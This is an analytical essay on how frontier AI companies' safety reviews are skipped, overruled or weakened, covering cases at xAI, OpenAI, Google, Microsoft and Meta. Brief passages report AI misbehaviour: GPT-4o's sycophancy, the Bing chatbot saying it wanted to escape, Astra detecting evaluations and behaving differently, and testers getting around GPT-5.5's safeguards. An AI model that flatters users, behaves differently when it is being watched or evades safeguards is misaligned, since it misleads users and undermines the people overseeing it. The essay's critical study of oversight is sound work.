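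xAI's defence was that the threshold did not apply because this was a model for coding. The argument is not silly in itself. A test built around conversation may tell us little about a tool that mostly edits files, and a framework could sensibly set different limits for different products. But the time to write such a limit into the rule was a week earlier, when xAI published it. An exemption that appears only after a model has failed the test looks much more like a waiver, and xAI could have recorded it as one.

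Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater for a model that takes actions than for one that only talks. Honesty also matters in coding. A programmer who asks whether the tests passed needs a true answer, particularly if the model has made a hundred changes that nobody will read line by line. MASK may measure that sort of honesty poorly, but in that case xAI needed a better test for coding models rather than no limit.

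A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit. The rule may have worked, with xAI training the model until it complied, or xAI may have trained it for this particular test. A single score isn't enough to tell which. The Midas Project's account is the only source for the Grok case, but its central claims are simple enough that xAI could easily rebut them if they were wrong.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and a condition from another column

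On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI reviewed the release, and the dispute is about whether one set of safeguards was compulsory.

The Preparedness Framework lists cybersecurity risks and safeguards in separate columns of a table. For a High model, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment, with no further condition. According to the risk column, a model that could get past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction), leave the company unable to track or reduce any other risk.

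OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) applied the condition in the risk column to the safeguards as well. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said OpenAI had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, so it considered the model exempt. OpenAI monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not have been adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment.

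The framework gives OpenAI's reading some support. It does not require misalignment safeguards for High capability in biology or AI self-improvement, and its only explanation for requiring them in cybersecurity is based partly on long-range autonomy. A separate table of risks that OpenAI was still studying also lists a "misalignment" safeguards report for High models as a possible response to long-range autonomy.

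On the text alone, the critics have the better argument, because the reason for a rule is not automatically a condition for applying it. A speed limit outside a school exists to protect children, but it still applies when none are there. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, had interpreted High cyber capability as probably enough to trigger the safeguards, ten months before the disputed release. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion.

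Even on OpenAI's reading, the exemption holds only if the model lacked long-range autonomy, and OpenAI had no robust test for that. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, and on the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. Other results in the system card are mixed. The model solved none of the challenges when the security company Irregular ran it on a benchmark of multi-stage cyber operations. But when the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it, the model was still producing new results on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI itself took the model's performance in simulated network attacks as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". According to Nolan, the Midas Project also said that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

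OpenAI's inconsistent handling of uncertainty within one document is more troubling than the disputed phrase. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that capability out, but treated it as below the relevant level for long-range autonomy even though it lacked robust tests and thresholds. If OpenAI had applied the cautious approach to both, the model would have needed the safeguards under either reading of the framework.

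The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release rather than in the release's safety report. This criticism is fair, and clarifying the rule earlier would have taken little effort. The timing also mattered legally, because SB 53 requires companies to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework, which it was rewriting by August 2026.

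### Gemini 3 Deep Think and the borrowed evaluation

A company can also class a release as something it has already reviewed. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer reasoning before it answers. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with unfamiliar puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) notes that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified the results.

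Google's rule at the time called for a further risk assessment when a later version of a model had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. By Gallagher's account, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations of that model applied. Google DeepMind had published those as its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had done additional safety evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch.

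A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes it as "the next iteration in the Gemini 3 series" and as Google's most advanced model for complex tasks. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on this model, and that the public had therefore been using an unannounced frontier model for seven days. The timing makes this inference plausible but does not prove it.

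Google's first answer may have been better than it sounded. A model can score much higher when it has more time to reason, even without retraining, and solving abstract puzzles is not dangerous in itself. According to Google's framework, its evaluators also try to equip a model with the kind of additions later products will use. If they did this well with Gemini 3 Pro in November, their results might have covered a stronger Deep Think.

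The rule, however, covered performance in general, not only dangerous capabilities, and a score that had nearly tripled is hard to call immaterial. A further assessment therefore seems to have been due whichever model Deep Think was built on, unless Google did not regard Deep Think as a version of the model at all. The additional evaluations may have been that assessment. If so, Google followed its rule, and the remaining complaint is that it didn't publish the results. If they were a few lighter checks, the classification allowed Google to release a major change while relying on its predecessor's documentation. Google's brief answers don't make clear which it was.

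Google could defend the same case more easily under the version of the framework it published two months later. It could concede that performance had risen and argue only that the rise did not undermine the earlier case for safety.

### How small updates add up

Version 3.0 of Google's framework also did not specify which earlier version staff should compare an update with. The choice matters a lot when a company releases many small updates, because their effects compound.

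Under a hypothetical rule, an update needs a full review if it scores at least 10% higher than the version before it. The company has just reviewed a model that scores 100 on an open-ended measure of capability. It then releases five updates, each scoring 8% higher than the version before it.

| Update | Score | Gain over previous version | Gain over the reviewed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108.0 | 8% | 8.0% |
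| 2 | 116.6 | 8% | 16.6% |
| 3 | 126.0 | 8% | 26.0% |
| 4 | 136.0 | 8% | 36.0% |
| 5 | 146.9 | 8% | 46.9% |

No update reaches 10%, so every update is correctly classified and none gets a review, yet the public ends up with a model 47% more capable than the one the reviewers approved. In general, *n* updates that each raise the score by a fraction *g* multiply it by (1 + *g*)ⁿ. As long as *g* is below the trigger, there is no limit to how much the score can rise without a review. With updates of only 1%, it would double after 70 releases.

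Now suppose that staff compare each update with the last version that had a full review. The first update is 8% better and goes out without a review. The second is 16.6% better than the reviewed model, so it needs a review before release. If it passes, it becomes the new baseline. The third update is 8% above that and goes out, the fourth is 16.6% above it and needs a review, and the fifth goes out. The company has done two reviews instead of none, and any version 10% or more above the last reviewed one must be reviewed before release. Splitting a large change into smaller pieces no longer avoids review, because the pieces add up. If each update were a 1% improvement, the tenth would trigger a review.

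Google adopted this baseline in version 3.1. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework measures change from the last update of the model's report, which comes close to the same baseline if each update is based on a full assessment. A footnote in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is less clear about the baseline. It says that a model fine-tuned from one that OpenAI found to be below High will ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capability has increased significantly. If OpenAI then fine-tunes that model again, the footnote does not specify whether to measure the increase from the first fine-tuned version or from the model that OpenAI actually assessed.

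For the fixed baseline to work, only a full review can reset it. If a quick test also resets it, staff are back to comparing each version with the one before. The scores must also remain comparable, which is difficult when companies keep replacing their tests. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI added harder scenarios to its simulated network attacks and ran some earlier models on them, but it reported no results on the new scenarios for GPT-5.2 Thinking. When results like these are missing, the company has to run the last reviewed model on the new test to measure the change. Keeping an old test can also hide improvement, because a model that already solves 95% of a benchmark can't score 10% higher on it, however much more capable it becomes.

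Comparing the capability scores of model versions misses changes made outside the model. In the months after a review, one team might connect a chatbot to the web, another might loosen a filter that was blocking too many harmless questions, and a third might rewrite the system prompt. Each team could reasonably class its own change as minor. Only someone who compared the whole product with the one in the review file would see how much had changed.

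## How are required approvals skipped or overruled?

A change can go live without approval even when everyone agrees that approval is required. Staff can release it without asking, or someone can report that the reviewers approved it when they didn't. An executive can also hear the reviewers' objections and go ahead anyway, which the rules often permit. A technical lock may stop an engineer from skipping a review, but it can't stop an executive who has the authority to proceed.

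The known cases became public mostly through leaks, lawsuits and corporate apologies. They are good evidence of how approvals fail, but not of how often they fail.

### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

OpenAI and Microsoft shared a safety board called the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft dates the board's procedures to 2021, well before any law required them. The two companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product.

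In 2022, Microsoft reportedly tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's clearance. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the test in an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, which drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw had told the New York Times that the Indian tests did not involve GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they did.

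Accounts differ on OpenAI's part in the test. According to Madhyamam Online's summary, OpenAI advised against it and Microsoft went ahead anyway. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, summarising Keach Hagey's reporting for the Wall Street Journal, writes in *OpenAI #12* that Altman allowed Microsoft to launch it. Either way, Microsoft evidently had a working copy of the model and could run it without the board's permission, so the approval requirement was a promise between two companies rather than a technical barrier.

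Indian users had reason to complain about Microsoft's chatbot, which called itself Sydney. Semafor quotes one who wrote on a Microsoft forum that it "either needs to be removed or fixed completely". A customer service representative answering questions there didn't seem to know what the chatbot was. In February 2023, after Sydney had alarmed American users too, Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin tweeted that it had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". Some of the Indian complaints may have concerned an older model, but Microsoft was missing warnings from its own users, which makes a test a poor substitute for a review.

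It is less clear that a review would have prevented the trouble. Microsoft says the joint board did review GPT-4. The Bing chatbot that the company launched in February 2023 still told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and wanted to escape, according to Fortune (2023).

OpenAI's directors were slow to learn of the test. The New Yorker, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, reported that an employee stopped one director, Tasha McCauley, as she left a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said it "just was kind of completely ignored". If so, the company also lost the chance to decide whether to stop the test, review it late or change its arrangement with Microsoft.

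### xAI's unauthorised prompt changes

A chatbot's system prompt is often a text file, and many companies handle changes to it like changes to code. An engineer proposes an edit, and the software passes it to the live service only after a colleague has read and approved it. One person can skip this review if the system lets administrators approve their own edits or lets engineers change the live copy directly.

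In February 2025, users of xAI's chatbot, Grok, found an instruction in its prompt to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, wrote on X that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and that xAI had reversed it once people pointed it out. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. Even if that is true, it doesn't explain why one employee could change the prompt alone.

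It happened again within three months. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone edited the prompt for the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. Grok then began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about unrelated subjects. xAI said on X that the edit had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated company policy. It admitted that its code review process for prompts "was circumvented", but did not say who had done it or how.

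xAI promised three fixes:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could see every change.
- It would add checks to prevent employees from modifying the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock and respond to problems that automated systems missed.

Soon after the fixes, in early July 2025, Grok's published prompt gained an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in replies on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised four days later. It said an update to code that fed instructions to the bot had made Grok echo users' extremist posts, and that the update had been live for 16 hours.

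Publishing the prompts worked to some extent, since outsiders could see the new instruction and argue about it. The round-the-clock monitoring did not work well, because the chatbot answered the public in that state for 16 hours. The promised lock on unreviewed edits is harder to judge, although a harmful change still reached the public. xAI did not describe the July update as unauthorised, so its reviewers may have approved it, in which case the lock may have worked. They may also never have seen it, if the new checks covered the prompt but not the surrounding code, in which case the lock was too narrow.

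### The disputed GPT-4 approvals

In the winter of 2022, Altman reportedly told OpenAI's directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director who specialised in AI policy, later learned that the safety board had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises this account from an excerpt of Hagey's book on Altman.

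A false report of this kind can do damage even if the company never releases the unapproved features. Directors who hear that all three approvals are complete will move on to the next item, but they would probably ask why if they knew that two were outstanding. The person making the report also risks little, because directors seldom check with the reviewers themselves.

Altman could have innocently mistaken an informal go-ahead for a formal approval, or mixed up which features the board had finished reviewing. Hagey's account also rests largely on people who were in conflict with Altman. But Mira Murati repeated the similar allegation about GPT-4 Turbo under oath, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Two such episodes make a mix-up less likely, although they don't rule it out.

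Altman seems not to have answered the charge about the three enhancements. He told the New Yorker that he did not remember some of the other incidents it described, and he disputed its version of others. OpenAI's main response came in March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale reviewed his dismissal and return. The company said the directors had fired him because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety, and that his conduct had not required his removal.

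This response only partly answers the allegation. A false report about a safety approval is a reason to lose trust in a chief executive, even if the product turns out to be safe. Mowshowitz's description of the investigation as "mostly fake" is partisan, but OpenAI published only a summary of the review's conclusions, so outsiders can't check whether the lawyers examined the GPT-4 approvals at all.

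The dispute resurfaced in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", Piedmont Exedra reported. Musk's lawyers also paid David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to testify as an expert witness. He said that if Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review and falsely said it needed none, a board could not accept that conduct even if the model proved safe. Schizer was right, whether or not Altman did this. Nobody could have known before the release that the model was safe, and a board that excuses such conduct because the outcome was good encourages executives to take the same risk again.

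The verdict did not settle what Altman told the directors. The jury found OpenAI and its founders not liable and concluded that Musk had sued too late, according to Dechert (2026), the law firm that represented Microsoft.

A written record would prevent most such disputes. If the joint board had issued a dated decision for each feature and sent it directly to OpenAI's directors, Altman could not have misreported it, and Toner would not have had to find out for herself.

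### Google's launch of Bard

People involved in Google's release of its chatbot Bard in March 2023 disagree about what happened to the reviewers' advice, though the release is often described as an override. The New York Times reported in April that two reviewers working for Jen Gennai, who led the company's responsible innovation group, had assessed Bard's risks and recommended against releasing it. According to the newspaper's sources, Gennai removed the recommendation from their assessment and played down the risks. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

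Gennai gave a different account. She told the Times that the reviewers were not supposed to recommend for or against the launch, because Bard was an experiment. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions in their evaluation and added further risks to it. She told Bloomberg, which also investigated the launch, that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business, who decided to proceed with a limited experimental launch, with further training, stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

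Gennai's account is compatible with part of the reviewers' story, since she could have added risks to the list and also deleted the conclusion that Google should not launch. The most important question is whether the senior leaders knew that two reviewers had reached that conclusion. If they knew and launched anyway, they overrode the advice. If they didn't know, they couldn't weigh it, and Gennai had in effect made part of their decision for them. A list of risks is a poor substitute for a recommendation, because every new product has such a list and most products still launch.

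Google's case is stronger because it released Bard as an experiment, with a waiting list and a warning that it could be wrong. Both precautions limited the harm and left room to correct mistakes. But someone still has to decide that an experiment on the public is safe enough to begin. If the reviewers had no say in that decision, Google should have told them so before they wrote their evaluation.

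### OpenAI's decision to launch the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o despite some expert testers' unease. Offline evaluations were generally favourable, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Sycophancy was not on the testers' list of things to check, and some testers were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI later described the choice as whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of the users' response, and has since called this "the wrong call".

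This was a weak form of override. The testers' checks were advisory and they had made no formal finding against the launch, so the company broke no rule by going ahead. Their unease was also vague. Experienced testers probably feel that something is slightly off about many models that turn out to be fine, so a company that stopped for every such comment would release very little.

The favourable user tests were weaker evidence than they looked. The update included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI then judged the model partly by the same kind of ratings in its A/B tests. If users tend to reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will do well on such a test. The expert testers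 applied a different standard, so their doubts deserved more weight than a simple count of good and bad results would give them.

Besides launching or cancelling the update, OpenAI could have asked the testers to spend another few days working out what bothered them, or given it to volunteers first. Nothing urgent depended on a personality update, so waiting would have done little harm.

OpenAI started a full rollback on Monday 28 April, four days after the release began. It took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. Besides making behaviour a possible reason to block a launch, it promised to:

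- approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, taking both measurements and testers' judgements into account;
- give spot checks and hands-on testing more weight in the final decision;
- add tests for sycophancy to the deployment process and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests;
- let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before launch;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

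Explicit approval is probably the most useful of these promises. A named person now has to confirm that the model behaves acceptably, whereas previously a release could go ahead if no result blocked it. This would not stop a decision-maker from again trusting the user ratings more than the testers, but it would show who made that choice.

### Who can overrule OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the chief executive or his delegate can overrule the Safety Advisory Group and makes the final decision on a launch, including whether to accept any remaining risk.

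The board can in turn reverse the chief executive's decisions or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can review his decisions and demand reports from him. OpenAI gave the committee its present form in September 2024 and named Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as its chair, according to Fortune (2024). Altman had announced a few months earlier that he would lead the committee himself. Fortune suggested that OpenAI removed him to address concerns about conflicts of interest.

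His removal matters because a chief executive should not hear appeals against his own decisions. But the committee is not fully separate from the business. All but one of the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation also sat on the board of its for-profit company, the New Yorker reported in 2026. A director with duties to both has to weigh the commercial cost of a delay against its safety benefit. This is one reason for proposals to give an independent body a veto.

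The committee also depends on what people tell it. OpenAI's directors already had the power to fire Altman in 2022, but it didn't help them while they were unaware of what had happened in India. If the Safety Advisory Group sends its objections only to the chief executive, the committee may not learn of an override until after the launch, when reversing it means withdrawing a product that millions of people are using.

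### When an override is legitimate

Reviewers can be wrong, and a company needs a way to proceed when they are. They may also be too cautious, since people will blame them if a release causes harm but rarely if a useful product arrives late. A delay can also cause harm, for example if the new model has better safeguards than the one it would replace. Giving reviewers the final decision would not remove these problems.

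Executives have the opposite bias. They gain revenue, reputation and an advantage over competitors from a launch, while much of the harm falls on outsiders. The person with the power to override therefore often has the strongest reason to misuse it. This is a good reason to make overrides hard to hide, even if the company allows them.

One person should make the decision under their own name. Gennai said that a group of senior leaders decided to launch Bard. Deciding as a group may have been sensible, but it meant that no individual clearly accepted the risk. OpenAI's framework is better on this point because it gives final responsibility to the chief executive or a delegate.

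That person should also write down the reasons before the launch and respond to the reviewers' findings. A statement like "We considered the risks and decided to proceed" would fit any release. A useful record for the GPT-4o update might have read: "Two testers dislike the model's tone. We are launching because users prefer it, and we will withdraw it if complaints rise." Someone could then have asked whether user preference was the right measure, and the company could have compared the prediction with the result after the launch. The record should include the reviewers' recommendation in their own words, so that nobody can soften it as it passes up the company.

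Finally, reviewers need a way to appeal before the launch. Suppose that whenever OpenAI's chief executive rejected a recommendation to delay, the Safety Advisory Group could take the dispute to the Safety and Security Committee, and the release had to wait up to three days for an answer. If the committee agreed with the chief executive, the release would go ahead at most three days late, which is a short delay for a planned launch. In a real emergency, such as having to roll back a dangerous model, the company could act first and the committee could hear the appeal afterward.

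An appeal like this also requires reviewers who are willing to use it. OpenAI's framework lets employees request a summary of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and report suspected violations of the policy. But an override that the policy permits isn't a violation, so a reviewer who thinks the decision is reckless needs a separate right to object. She also needs some assurance that she won't lose her job for objecting, since the executive she is challenging may have a say in her promotion.

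## How can a review take place and still be weakened?

Reviewers can only object to problems they find. If they have only three days, or test a version that the company later changes, they may find nothing wrong. No executive then has to overrule them, and the company can truthfully record that it completed its review.

### GPT-4o's week of tests

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. According to a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the Sun Journal, some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, and testers completed them in a single week. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began, and one of the Post's three anonymous sources said, "We basically failed at the process." Meyer (2024), also citing unnamed sources, reports in *OpenAI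 suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that the testing period was nine days.

An anonymous member of OpenAI's preparedness team told the Post that the timing was "squeezed", but that a week was enough to complete the tests. The team had rehearsed them beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also agreed with the company's leaders, including Mira Murati, that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had committed to allow more time in future. OpenAI also postponed the model's voice feature to the autumn for further safety tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*.

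The fallback plan was a good idea because it allowed OpenAI to act on a bad result without missing its launch date. Because of the rehearsals, the week of tests represented more than a week of work. The party is weaker evidence than it sounds, since staff expected the model to pass and companies plan launches in advance.

More worryingly, the team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results. A company can run more tests at once by paying for more computers and evaluators, but the people who advise on the launch still need time to read and debate the results. The accounts contain no claim that OpenAI skipped a required test, so the review appears to have been weakened rather than bypassed.

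### From months to days

Eleven months after GPT-4o's launch, the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to evaluate OpenAI's o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, people involved complained that the tests were less thorough and lacked resources. Sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with its competitors. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

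The comparison may exaggerate the change. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. The "days" may describe only the time testers had with the last version. Even so, this was not the extra time that Held had promised.

The newspaper also reported that the tests had become narrower. OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning models for dangerous tasks, to measure how much they could help someone who trained them for misuse, but it had done this only with older, less capable models. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI confirmed that it had not done this fine-tuning before releasing its latest flagship. It had tested versions trained to be helpful without refusing harmful requests. OpenAI considered this appropriate because outsiders could use its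 models only through its own service and could not download and retrain them. This is a reasonable argument about which test fits the risk, but it also favours the cheaper test.

Outside testers have had anything from a few days to a month since then:

- METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before its release in 2025, but it had access to GPT-5 four weeks before release later that year.
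- External evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.
- Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with GPT-6 Astra in 2026 and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

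The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators who have three weeks or less can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed.

Apollo's three days were only part of the outside testing of Astra, because the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also examined Astra. AISI had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 but did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Mythos 5.1 still had some outside scrutiny because METR tested it.

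### How much difference does an extra week make?

A simple model shows roughly how much cutting testing time lowers the chance of finding a flaw. Suppose a new AI model has one serious flaw, and testers find flaws of this kind at an average rate of 0.2 per week, or after an average wait of five weeks. If a testing period of *T* weeks is divided into *n* short slices, the chance of finding the flaw in any one slice is about 0.2*T*/*n*, so the chance of missing it in every slice is (1 − 0.2*T*/*n*)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−0.2*T*), so the chance of finding the flaw is 1 − e^(−0.2*T*).

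| Testing time | Chance of finding the flaw at 0.2 per week | Chance at 0.4 per week |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 8% | 16% |
| 1 week | 18% | 33% |
| 4 weeks | 55% | 80% |
| 12 weeks | 91% | 99% |
| 26 weeks | 99% | Over 99% |

The early weeks of a review add the most to the chance of finding the flaw. Cutting a review from 26 weeks to 12 lowers that chance by about 9 percentage points, while cutting it from four weeks to one lowers it by 37. So a company that no longer spends six months on tests may be only slightly less likely to find the flaw, but one that has gone from a month to a week is probably much less likely to. It hardly matters whether GPT-4o's testers had seven days or nine, since two more days would raise the chance only from 18% to 23%.

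The rate of 0.2 is invented, and nobody knows the true rate for a flaw that hasn't been found. The formula also assumes that the rate stays constant, that testers recognise the flaw when they see it, and that the flaw doesn't disappear or change during the tests. The constant rate is the least realistic assumption. If testers spend the first fortnight building tools and learning how the model behaves, a one-week review will find even less than the formula predicts. If testers find the easy flaws first, later weeks will turn up fewer.

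OpenAI's reply about automation fits the model well. The result depends on the rate multiplied by the time, so a company that doubles the rate can halve the testing period without losing anything. One week would be as good as twelve if better tools raised the rate from 0.2 to 2.4 per week. Automation might achieve this, because an automated attacker can try far more prompts in a night than a person can in a month. Skilled people can raise the rate too. AISI's experts needed only six hours to find a way around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

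But tools mostly speed up the search for flaws that someone has thought to look for. Suppose automation raises the rate at which testers find familiar flaws tenfold, from 0.2 to 2 per week, and leaves the rate for unfamiliar ones at 0.2. After one week, the testers will have had an 86% chance of finding a familiar flaw but only an 18% chance of finding an unfamiliar one. The sycophancy in OpenAI's GPT-4o update was an unfamiliar flaw in this sense.

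More testing time may not help much if a model can detect that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one of the higher reasoning settings and 51% at the highest. Given this awareness and the short testing window, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

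### Testing a version that the public never gets

Longer tests can also weaken a review. If outside evaluators start a month before the launch, the developer will probably keep training the model, and Charnock and colleagues warn that the released version may differ too much from the tested one. A former OpenAI technical employee told the Financial Times that testing checkpoints, the versions saved during training, was bad practice. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

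A review can leave a gap even when the version tested is nearly identical to the one released. *Scope of testing*, a part of OpenAI's system card for its o1 model, describes two versions, a near-final checkpoint and the release of 5 December 2024. Between them, OpenAI trained the model to follow instructions and formats better. It ran its standard safety tests on the release version, but judged that its frontier-risk results for the earlier checkpoint still applied. OpenAI was open about this and fairly careful. But a model that follows instructions better might also be better at carrying out a long dangerous task, so OpenAI's judgement needed some supporting evidence, such as a repeat of the most relevant frontier tests.

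Companies that test an earlier version of a model can also make the practice sound better than it is. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked developers whether their latest flagship was the same version that had gone through the final round of safety evaluations. OpenAI chose "Yes", then explained that it had tested an earlier checkpoint and confirmed the automated results on the final one, which strictly contradicts its answer. Repeating the automated tests is a sensible precaution, but it does not repeat the work of human red-teamers, who may have been the only ones to notice something odd.

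By 2026 the better system cards were more precise about which version of a model had been tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. The two products use the same trained model with different safeguards, and each section identifies which of them Anthropic tested. External testers, however, saw "different iterations of the model". OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but gave Apollo what its system card calls a "near-final, representative version" of Astra. Readers need to know what changed afterwards to judge OpenAI's claim that this version was representative.

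The safeguards around a model can also change, even if the model stays the same. After AISI found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards in April 2026, OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own external red-teaming had confirmed that the final configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber attack of this kind. OpenAI may well have been right, but AISI was unable to verify that configuration before the launch, so its result applied only to the safeguards that OpenAI had replaced. A testing schedule therefore needs time to repeat the test after a fix, which the simple model above does not include.

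### Letting software approve the launch

Automating a test is different from automating the decision that follows it, and Meta planned to automate much of the decision. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, reported for NPR on internal documents showing that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. These assessments cover changes to Meta's apps in general, not only to its AI models, but the documents show that Meta was also considering automating reviews of AI safety and risks to young people.

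Human risk assessors previously had to approve an update before a product team could release it to billions of users. Under the new system, the team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which identifies the risks and lists requirements. The team itself verifies that it has met them before launching. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team decides whether to ask for a human review.

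Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that human experts would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. It also pointed to its spending on privacy, which TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* puts at over $8 billion. Decisions about users in the European Union would stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland. By May 2025, the company was expanding the system elsewhere.

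The 90% figure could be reasonable if nine changes in ten really are trivial, because quick automated answers would free the reviewers for the tenth. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that automation could cut duplicated work, provided that humans kept a check on it. But the system's information about a project comes from the team that wants to launch it. An AI reviewer cannot check for a risk that the questionnaire leaves out unless someone designed it to look further, and a team that doesn't recognise a risk as new will not ask for a human reviewer. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Meta's audits could catch missed risks, but an audit after the launch would do so only once users had been exposed.

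AI developers have automated much of their testing. For Astra, OpenAI used automated attackers to look for weaknesses and other models to judge many of the results, but its framework leaves the launch decision to people. Human judgement also matters in interpreting the results. When OpenAI's staff reviewed one set of cases in which a monitoring model had apparently missed Astra's misbehaviour, they found that most of the misses came from faults in the test.

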